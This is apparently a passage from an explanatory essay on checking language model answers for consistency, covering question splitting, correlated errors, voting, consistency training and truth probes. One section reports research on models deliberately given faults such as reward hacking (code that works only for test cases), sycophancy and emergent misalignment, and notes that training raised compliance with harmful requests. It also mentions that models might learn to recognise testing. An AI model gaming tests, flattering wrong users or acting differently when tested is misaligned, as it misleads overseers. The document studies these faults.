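For the split on the council vote, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.66, so the composed answer is less noisy than the direct one. For the split on the tunnel, it is 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.32, so the composed answer is noisier. The tunnel split puts 80% of the weight on one conditional forecast, which leaves little room for errors to cancel. The line's prospects also depend so heavily on the tunnel that any error in Pr(R) greatly changes the composed answer. Splitting on an event that strongly affects P can therefore give a poor estimate, even though it is a good consistency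 check.

If the errors of the three routes were also independent, the evaluator could give the less noisy figures more weight, which would raise the average from 0.32 to 0.34. But the advantage of the council split depends on its own subanswers being independent. If both conditional forecasts contain the same error about the tunnel, the bracket rises from 0.66 to 1.16, and the direct answer is more reliable.

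Experiments with people have found benefits from this kind of split. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and through conditional probabilities that the researchers combined mathematically. The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students retook the questionnaire. The researchers attributed this to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme judgments. Some of the reduction in extreme judgments follows from the arithmetic, because a weighted average of two forecasts can't be more extreme than both of them.

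Splitting a question doesn't always improve accuracy. A 1994 study, *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested splits in which people estimate several quantities and multiply them. Across ten problems and 1,078 estimates from 280 people, splitting improved accuracy when the target was an extreme and uncertain value, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on an online forum, quotes a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people out. A language model doesn't get tired, but unfamiliar subquestions could well be a problem for it. For example, its training data probably contains more about when rail lines open than about when they open after a council refuses to pay.

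### When the answers are votes

The same problem affects answers that an evaluator can't average. Suppose two splits of a factual question each lead to the right answer 70% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If the errors are independent, both splits are right in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and give the same wrong answer in 0.9% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 10). An answer they agree on is therefore right about 98% of the time.

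Now suppose that in 20% of cases a shared cause, such as a false belief, leads both splits to the same wrong answer. To keep each split at 70% accuracy overall, let each be right 87.5% of the time in the remaining cases, independently of the other.

| | Independent errors | Shared cause in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both splits right | 49.0% | 61.3% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.9% | 20.1% |
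| Answers agree | 49.9% | 81.4% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 75% |

Agreement is now only slightly better evidence than a single answer, which is right 70% of the time. The splits also agree much more often than before, so an evaluator who knew only the agreement rate would probably put more trust in the model with the shared false belief.

Madhwal and colleagues say their disagreement test is useful because factual knowledge is usually stable while invented answers vary at random. That is close to assuming independent errors, and their results for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue don't fit it well. The model got about 54% of the questions right when answering directly and about 54% with the assistive method. If errors were independent and each question had ten equally likely wrong answers, the two methods would have agreed on 31% of the questions, and about 93% of the agreed answers would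 have been right. They actually agreed on 65%, and by the estimate given earlier only about 70% of those answers were right, so many of the invented answers must have been stable too.

### Measuring how often errors coincide

A dataset from Tarasov and Shridhar's *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024) can be used to estimate this correlation for several splits by one model. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to break each of 7,473 school mathematics problems into subquestions three times, and then to answer each set of subquestions. They published how many of the three sets led to the correct answer for 7,400 problems. The last column below shows the results expected from independent errors at the same overall accuracy.

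| Sets that led to the correct answer | Problems | Share | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,343 | 18% | 3% |
| 1 | 866 | 12% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 4,052 | 55% | 33% |

A single set led to the correct answer 69% of the time. At least two of the three sets did so on 70% of the problems, compared with 77% if the errors had been independent. A majority vote would therefore have gained almost nothing, apart from any ties it happened to break correctly. The correlation between the results of two sets is about 0.58, close to the 0.6 in the earlier table.

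Tarasov and Shridhar did not test voting. They generated the three sets by running the same prompt repeatedly with some randomness, so many of the splits may have been nearly the same, and deliberately different splits might do better. The correlation also arises because some problems are harder than others, and because a model that can't do a certain kind of calculation will fail however the problem is split.

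Using a different model for each split may not solve this, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

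| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and, where they had the data, shared design. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

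Random guessing is a low baseline for how often wrong answers match, because some wrong options are tempting enough to attract even unrelated models. Why the wrong answers match makes little difference to a vote. In the example of two splits with 70% accuracy, if wrong answers matched 60% of the time, agreed answers would be right 90% of the time instead of 98%, even if the two splits went wrong on unrelated questions. The larger drop, to 75%, comes mostly from splits going wrong on the same questions.

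### Experiments with actual votes

Few published experiments take a vote over deliberately different splits of the same question. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) reports one. The Hi-Q system searches a collection of documents for the answer to a question. If the passages it finds don't answer the whole question, it splits the question in two and tries again with each part. In the experiment, the system generated up to three versions of the first split, each built around a different intermediate fact. It worked through each version separately and took a majority vote, with a language model breaking ties. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and 1,000 questions from MuSiQue.

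| Splits | Answers that exactly matched the reference | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4% | 1.0× |
| 2 | 38.3% | 1.8× |
| 3 | 39.0% | 2.6× |

With three splits instead of one, the system got 16 more questions right out of 1,000, at 2.6 times the cost, and some of that gain could be chance. The Hi-Q researchers conclude that one split is better value. They think a bad first split rarely does lasting damage, because when the system can't find support for an answer to a subquestion, it leaves the subquestion unanswered and then refines it.

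That may be true, but the system still got more than 60% of the questions wrong, so a vote had many errors to correct. If three splits had each been right 37.4% of the time, with independent errors and wrong answers that never matched, the vote would have been right about 46% of the time, even with ties broken at random. The remaining errors most likely came from things all three attempts shared, such as the document collection, the search method and the model that read the passages. The system may also have had few chances to vary its approach. It split only 45% of MuSiQue questions in the researchers' general statistics, and if the same rule applied here, the three attempts could hardly differ on the rest.

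The three attempts also combined subanswers in the same way, so voting over several splits wouldn't necessarily correct errors made in that step. Such errors can be common when a language model does the combining. In a separate test on 400 constructed questions, the Hi-Q researchers supplied the correct split and kept the search and the reading of each part the same. Combining the subanswers two at a time gave the right final answer 98.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% when combining them all in one step.

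Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, varied the interpretation of the question instead of the split. They had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question, had another model, such as GPT-4, answer all three, and took a majority vote. They judged each vote against its best single interpretation or model, and concluded that voting over interpretations worked better than voting among three different models. But for GPT-4, asking the original question directly beat the vote over interpretations on two of the three question sets.

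| Question set | GPT-4, original question | GPT-4, vote over three interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 77.9% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 69.7% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 81.8% |

On BoolQ and StrategyQA, accuracy was also lower on each of the three interpretations than on the original question, so the vote combined three less accurate answers. A weaker model had written the interpretations, and some may have changed the question's meaning. Voting can also make a poor set of answers worse. On PubMedQA, Llama 2, an older open model, scored 42% on the original question, between 8% and 15% on the three interpretations, and 5% after voting.

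Votes can help a lot when the methods fail on different problems. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 math problems with their answers but with one number removed from each problem, and asked it to find that number. The model used three methods, which were reasoning in words, writing equations for a solver, and writing a program that used the solver. On problems adapted from GSM8K, the best single method was right 48.6% of the time, and a majority vote over all three was right 58.3% of the time. Each method contributed three answers to the vote, so repeated sampling probably accounts for part of the gain. But Deb and colleagues also found many problems that only one method could solve.

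Checking each proposed number raised the figure further, to 65.3%. The model put the number back into the problem, solved it in the usual direction and compared the result with the answer supplied at the start. This check could reject a wrong number even if all three methods had produced it, because it used a correct answer from outside the model.

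## Training a model until its answers agree

Voting on or averaging a model's answers leaves the model unchanged, so it will contradict itself again on the next question. Consistency training updates the model and, unlike the check that Deb and colleagues used to reject wrong numbers, needs no correct answer from outside, which makes it attractive for questions that nobody can grade.

### The objective

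Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss normally depends on one answer at a time, for example on how far a forecast was from the outcome. Pres and colleagues add a term that depends on several answers together. They write the objective as a score to maximise. With the signs turned round, so that lower is better, it is

L(θ) = L₀(θ) + λ × E[d(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

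θ stands for the model's parameters and L₀ for the ordinary loss. The x's are related questions, the y's are the model's answers to them, and d measures how much the answers disagree. E is the average over the answers the model might give, and the weight λ sets how much agreement counts. The simplest choice of d is 0 if the answers pass a consistency check and 1 if they fail. For probabilities, d could be the squared difference between a direct and a composed forecast.

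A pass-or-fail penalty jumps between 1 and 0, so it provides no useful gradient for adjusting the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model try out answers and rewarding it when they agree. Researchers can also have the model answer sets of related questions, discard the sets whose answers disagree, and train it on the rest. This filtering reinforces the answers the model already gives consistently, including the wrong ones.

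If λ is very large or L₀ is missing, the model can reach a low loss without learning anything, as the medical model did by answering "Yes" to everything. Pres and colleagues also worry about excessive caution, since a model that replies "it is hard to say" to every question never contradicts itself. They suggest either training on ordinary examples at the same time or penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

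### The case for comparing answers

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives an example that shows why judging answers one at a time can leave a model inconsistent. Suppose a model learns from equal amounts of text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first wrote 70% of the formal passages, and the second wrote 70% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Someone who buys a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sells it at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

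A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't make the two answers agree, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the right predictions about the text. In the training data, style is evidence about who is writing. But when a user asks a question, the user's style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. An ordinary loss has no term that compares the two answers.

Pres and colleagues also argue that developers have used most of the public text that is easy to get, and that models trained on it still contradict themselves. They add that it is often easier to say how two answers should relate than to write either one, and that a language model can do much of the checking. Theirs is a position paper, and they hope that training on some consistency rules will carry over to others, as training on some instructions taught models to follow instructions in general. The prompts that made GPT-4 better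 at negation and worse at paraphrasing are a reason to doubt this, although a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training.

Pres and colleagues also discuss what could go wrong. A model trained to treat related inputs alike may do worse on tasks where context should matter. Larger models without built-in rules about structure have often overtaken models that had them. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might also encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. Pres and colleagues don't think these concerns are decisive, and they don't argue for perfect consistency.

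### Which answer moves

The penalty measures how much the answers disagree but doesn't identify which one is wrong. In the rail line example, the direct forecast was 0.30 and the split on the council vote gave 0.40. Raising the direct forecast to 0.40 would reduce the penalty to zero, and so would lowering the two conditional forecasts from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.45 and 0.15, since 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.30.

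Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap and the algorithm can adjust all four forecasts freely. Moving the direct forecast by 0.01 changes the gap by 0.01. Moving either conditional forecast by the same amount changes it by 0.005, and moving Pr(Q) changes it by 0.004. The direct forecast therefore moves most, and it meets the forecast implied by the other three at about 0.36.

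| What training changes | Pr(P) | Pr(Q) | Pr(P given Q) | Pr(P given not Q) | Composed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Direct forecast only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Conditional forecasts only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All four, by gradient descent | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| All four, to a trivial solution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

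The figure of 0.36 comes from the formula for the composed answer, not from evidence about the rail line. The formula gives the direct forecast the most influence on the gap. In a real model the four forecasts also share parameters, so the outcome depends on which forecast changes most easily when those parameters are updated.

The safeguard against drift doesn't solve this. Suppose L₀ is the sum of the squared changes to the four original forecasts. Training shrinks the gap from 0.10 to about 0.04 with λ = 1, and to less than 0.01 with λ = 10. As λ grows, the forecasts approach the same 0.36, because that row is the consistent set closest to the original forecasts. Staying close to those forecasts is useful only if they were good. Ordinary examples help more when they bear on one of the four numbers. If records of past council votes pull Pr(Q) down to 0.25, the composed answer is already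 0.30 and the other forecasts don't need to change.

The choice of direction also matters when a model describes itself. If a model claims to be honest and then deceives a user, its description doesn't match its behaviour. Pres and colleagues distinguish training that changes the description to fit the behaviour from training that changes the behaviour to fit the description. The first produces a model that admits to deceiving people, and the second produces a model that stops deceiving them. Both models pass the same consistency check.

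### Moving only the answer

Iterated amplification specifies in advance that the direct answer changes to match the subanswers. A person combines the subanswers without changing them, and the model then trains to give the combined answer directly. In the rail line example, the direct forecast moves to 0.40 and the council vote figures don't change. A subanswer can change in a later round only if someone splits that subquestion too.

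If the subanswers are correct and the rule for combining them is sound, the model learns a correct answer with this method, whereas a symmetric penalty could shift the subanswers to fit a wrong direct answer.

The advantage depends on a rule that turns the subanswers into exactly one answer. Many consistency rules only set limits. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage breaks such a rule. Even if 40% is correct, the rule only caps the chance of winning at 40%. Amplification would have no target to train on, whereas a penalty could still lower the first number or raise the second. In most questions of policy or design, the subanswers probably also narrow the choice without settling it.

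Always moving the direct answer to match the subanswers also doesn't make the subanswers right. With the split on the tunnel, the same procedure moves the direct forecast to 0.26. If the model trains on both splits with a squared-error loss, it settles on 0.33, the average of 0.40 and 0.26, which matches neither. In the conflicts that Madhwal and colleagues classified, always moving the direct answer would have made about as many answers wrong as it corrected.

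### Rewarding the most common answer

Another way to choose a target is to have the model answer a question many times and use its most common answer. Training then rewards the replies that match that answer. This method needs no labels and can improve accuracy for a while.

Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model answers correctly in 60% of its replies. On the other four, it answers correctly in 30% of its replies and gives one particular wrong answer in 50%. Its average accuracy is 48% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). Training the model on its most common answers makes it give them every time, which raises its accuracy to 60%.

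The reward can't improve the model any further, because every reply now matches the majority and earns the full reward on all ten questions, including the four the model always gets wrong. Before training, the wrong majorities were slightly less stable than the right ones (50% against 60%), but now an evaluator learns nothing by repeating a question. The reward also doesn't prevent further decline, because a model that gave the same reply to every question would earn it in full.

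This method can raise accuracy by at most the difference between the accuracy of the vote and that of a single answer. That difference can be small, or negative on hard questions, since Ding found that GPT-4.1's most stable answers to graduate-level questions were wrong about half the time. Voting over splits doesn't look much more promising. On the school mathematics problems that GPT-3.5 split three times, rewarding the model for matching the vote could have raised its accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

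### Training across framings

Most research on training for agreement concerns framing. Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed bias-augmented consistency training, which pairs a neutral prompt with a version that contains a leading cue, such as the user's own wrong answer. The method trains the model to respond to the leading prompt as it did to the neutral one. Irpan and colleagues (2025) added a version called activation consistency training, which compares the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) instead of its replies.

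Chua and colleagues reported that their method reduced biased reasoning. Irpan and colleagues reported that consistency training helped against sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

Both methods change only the model's answer to the leading prompt. This improves the model if its answers to neutral prompts are better than its answers to leading ones, which is often a reasonable assumption. Comparisons between splits provide no neutral answer to use as the target. For example, splitting the rail question by the council vote is no more neutral than splitting it by the tunnel.

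### Seven methods on models with deliberate faults

Africa and Mani asked what happens when the starting point is bad. They gave open models one of four faults:

- Reward hacking: the model exploits loopholes in its tasks, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions too.
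- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. It learned this from about 20 examples in which the user was right.
- Spurious correlation: the model treats any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each trained five times per fault with different random seeds, and two models with 70 billion parameters, each trained once per fault. With four faults, this produced 108 faulty models. The rate at which each model showed its fault was measured before and after consistency training. In a typical run, the faulty model answered 500 new prompts, a method picked or altered the answers, and the model was trained on the result.

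| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The answer, out of three, to which the model gives the highest probability |
| Diverse decoding | The answer, out of three generated in different ways, that a separate ranking model prefers |
| Multi-view | Its plain answer, kept only if it matches a step-by-step answer or one in a structured data format |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a first draft |
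| Self-rewarding | Its answer with its own score from 0 to 5 attached |
| Bias-augmented | The response to a neutral prompt, as the target for a leading one |
| Activation | The activations on a neutral prompt, as the target for a leading one |

None of the seven methods splits a question into subquestions. The multi-view method comes closest, because a step-by-step answer may split the question, but it compares only the final answers. Only the multi-view, bias-augmented and activation methods compare answers to related prompts. The other four choose, revise or score answers to a single prompt, so "consistency training" is a broad term here.

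The next table gives the average percentage-point change in how often the smaller models showed each fault. Negative numbers are improvements. The last row is a control in which the model trained on one answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection.

| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate before training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 77.6% | 40.3% |
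| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
| Bias-augmented | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| Activation | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani relied mainly on how often a fault became less common. Across all methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in only 25%. (They give the total as 602 runs, but the runs behind these percentages add up to 682. The difference seems to come from counting 80 runs for the last two methods together instead of 80 for each.)

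The largest improvements may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do a task can't cheat on it. After bias-augmented and activation training, the models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam where guessing gets 25%. After the other methods, they scored about 52%. Damage could also explain some of the rise in sycophancy, because correcting a wrong divisor takes arithmetic and agreeing with it doesn't. The MMLU scores also need caution, because the averages for the 482 runs with the other five methods are about 52% when grouped by method but 33% when grouped by model.

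Among the five smaller models, nearly all of the rise in sycophancy also came from one. The first five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that has learned only to continue text. In the instruction-tuned version, which had further training on human feedback, the average change was −0.2. Africa and Mani conclude that this further training protects a model. But the average rise across all five smaller models was about 4 points, so the four besides the Llama base model must have averaged about 0.2. Two of those four, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, were base models too, so something about that particular Llama model may matter more than instruction tuning does.

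The 25% figure may also overstate the problem. It counts a run in which nothing changed as a run without a reduction, and a model that already agrees with every wrong user can't get worse.

The results also depended on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory because each model had only one seed, but they are still a reason not to expect the reduction in reward hacking to carry over to larger models.

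### Agreement or just more training

The control did about as well as most of the selection methods on reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but diverse decoding and the bias-augmented and activation methods reduced reward hacking much more. Simply training a faulty model on its own answers to new prompts seems to weaken some faults, perhaps because the new prompts and the style of the answers differ from those that produced the fault.

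Two further experiments support this. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if high-scoring answers have it more often than low-scoring ones, and less common if they have it less often. For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high, and the fault appears in 60% of those and 40% of the rest, or 50% overall. The best of three answers is a high-scoring one seven times out of eight, so selection raises the fault rate to 57.5%. Selection can never change the fault rate by more than the gap between high- and low-scoring answers. When they measured this gap, it was usually below 10 percentage points. They also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 on one model with the reward-hacking fault. Taking a single answer, with no selection, worked best or nearly best for all three methods they tried.

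Sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4 to 8 points with most of the methods. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection and revision cause the increase, but the evidence is thin. In direct comparisons over 20 pairs of runs, only the multi-view method was significantly more sycophantic than the control, and most of the methods also sampled their answers with more randomness than the control. The explanation also fits poorly with their own measurements, in which high-scoring answers were hardly more sycophantic than low-scoring ones.

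Their broader explanation is that training for agreement strengthens stable faults and weakens unstable ones. They compared the training answers from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the attempts to exploit loopholes took many forms. The explanation is plausible, and one would expect this pattern if agreement rewards whatever a model does reliably. But a difference between two models doesn't directly measure how stable one model is when someone rewords the question.

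Africa and Mani also explain why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models whose answers to neutral prompts were usually free of sycophancy. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the neutral answers often contained the fault, and training copied it. This explanation would follow from a method that changes only the led answer, but it fits their own example less well. The neutral prompt there asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. The damage to the models' abilities seems at least as likely a cause.

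Training also changed behaviour that it didn't target. On StrongREJECT, a test of how far models comply with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before any consistency training, and testing for problems again afterwards.

### Penalties for incoherent probabilities

The penalty can be more exact when the answers are probabilities, because the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those odds measures how incoherent they are. ArbitrageForecaster uses that profit to repair forecasts after the model has made them. Andrews proposes adding it to the training loss, with the bettor's total stake limited to one unit.

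This penalty is attractive because answers that incur no penalty can't fail any test of coherence on the same questions. Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistent spending choices and for inconsistent choices under uncertainty. He also suggests having a second model search for questions on which the first is likely to fail.

Even a complete penalty does not determine which coherent answers a model should move to. If a model gives 0.6 both to an event and to its opposite, the penalty is 0.1. It falls to zero if the answers become 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, or 1 and 0. Andrews accepts this and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. He reports no training experiments of his own, but cites earlier work in which training made probabilities more coherent, including a 2023 study by Betz and Richardson that used artificial data.

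Dragonevskiy trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters using a betting penalty. Before training, a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers across question formats or between a claim and its negation. Training against the most profitable bets reduced the profit on negations by a factor of about 100. The improvement carried over to a more complex consistency check that the training hadn't used.

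But half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Coherence permits this, since a model that gives 0.5 to every claim and its negation leaves the bettor nothing to exploit. Dragonevskiy had expected this and added a term that rewards calibration, meaning that claims to which the model gives 70% should turn out true about 70% of the time. With that term, the training met all the criteria he had set in advance, without losing accuracy on the test tasks. The calibration term depends on claims that someone can verify, so the version that worked still needed outside answers.

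He also proves, much as Predd and colleagues did, that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves their total Brier score whatever the outcome. He concludes that the penalty needn't conflict with accuracy. That argument is limited, as the collapsed runs show, because training can reduce the penalty without moving the forecasts toward the nearest coherent set.

To find out which part of the training produced the gains, Dragonevskiy also trained a model with the calibration term alone. That cut the profit on negations by a factor of about 2.4 but didn't produce the improvement across question formats, so that improvement came from the betting penalty. The gains also appeared in a second family of models and on a wording of negation not used in training, although some of the effect was specific to the wording. The results come from a single author and small models, and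 Dragonevskiy says the training did nothing to stop the models from stating false facts.

The 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly coherent, but it also became almost completely certain of its answers to most questions. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation passes the coherence check even if the claim is false.

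## Whether agreement picks out the correct answer

The three routes to the rail line forecast can produce the same wrong figure and pass the check, so identifying the correct figure requires something besides the check. A small problem from computer science shows exactly how much consistency can determine.

### Eight sets of answers that pass every check

Suppose a lamp has three switches. Each question gives a setting, such as 101 (the first and third switches are up), and asks whether the lamp is on. The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With eight settings, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers. We know only that the lamp is off when all the switches are down, and that each switch either does nothing or reverses the lamp whenever someone flips it. The correct answers then satisfy

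f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

Here each digit adds separately, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. For example, 110 is 100 + 010, so the answer for 110 must be the sum of the answers for those two settings. The same question can also be split into 101 + 011. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced a linearity test based on this rule in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990). The test picks x and y at random and checks whether a program's answer for x + y equals the sum of its answers for x and y.

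Only eight of the 256 sets of answers, one for each combination of working switches, pass for every x and y. All eight give 0 for the setting 000.

| Switches that work | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
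| First and third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two of these sets agree on exactly four of the eight settings. A model whose answers match a wrong row therefore passes every check but gets only 50% of the answers right, the same as random guessing.

An anchor is a question whose answer someone knows independently of the model. If someone tries each switch by itself and records the answers for 100, 010 and 001, only one row remains, and the rule gives all the other answers. With 20 switches, 20 anchors would settle more than a million questions. But the anchors must form a basis, which means every other setting is a sum of some of them and none of them is a sum of the others. Knowing the answers for 100, 010 and 110 leaves two rows, because the third answer follows from the first two and nobody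 has tried the third switch.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to repair a program that is right on most inputs, by splitting each input at random several ways and taking the majority answer. The repair finds the nearest consistent set of answers, which needn't be the correct one. Suppose the first and second switches work, but a model answers as if the first and third did, except on 110, where it correctly answers 0. Five of its eight answers are right, and 18 of the 64 possible checks fail. There are eight ways to write 110 as a sum of two settings, counting order, and six of them give 1, so a vote over the splits changes the answer to 1. Every check then passes, but only four answers are right.

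So checks narrow down the candidates, and anchors determine which of the remaining ones is selected. In the rail line example, the two splits involve seven probabilities but give only two equations, so five probabilities can still vary freely. For questions in ordinary language, nobody can list the candidates, and researchers have to test which one a method produces.

### Looking for truth inside a model

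Some researchers hoped that truth would need no anchors, because few other things in a language model would follow the rules of logic. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use this to find out what a model knows, even when its replies are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".
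2. Record the model's activations on each statement, and subtract the average for all "yes" statements or all "no" statements, so that the word itself gives less away.
3. Train a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The training uses no labels and doesn't change the model. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its loss on that question is

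[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

Across five models and ten question sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when its prompt began with a series of absurd wrong answers, but the probe's accuracy on that model didn't.

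The loss doesn't determine which side is "true". Swapping "true" and "false" leaves a perfect score perfect, and Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies. They also describe another kind of check that can settle this without labelled examples. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is the false side.

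### Other features that obey the rule

The negation rule turned out to leave much more open than the choice of labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be anything, such as containing an even number of letters. If the probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the loss is

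[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

In the lamp example, every question is linked to many others, so three anchors settle all the answers. The negation rule links a question only to its own opposite, so with ten questions, all 1,024 sets of answers satisfy the rule, and knowing one answer doesn't help determine the other nine.

The proof doesn't show that a simple probe could represent every such feature or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, the probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In the second, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes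 mostly predicted her opinion.

The third experiment, which tested whether probes could identify the topic of a text, is closer to what an evaluator should worry about. The prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her answer for the text being classified. Nearly half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers on company texts while doing well on all other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. An evaluator with anchors only on films and animals would not have detected the errors.

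The probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. The researchers point out that a probe in the second experiment could have got the same result by detecting whether the same word appeared twice in the prompt. They also found that a standard statistical method that ignores the negation rule made predictions similar to contrast-consistent search's, so the rule may have contributed little even to the original success.

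### Labels that predict one another

A later method came close to the accuracy of correct labels without using any. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of statements as true or false and scored the whole set of labels D:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled "true". P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label given all the others as examples, and α sets the balance between the two. The method starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if it raises the score.

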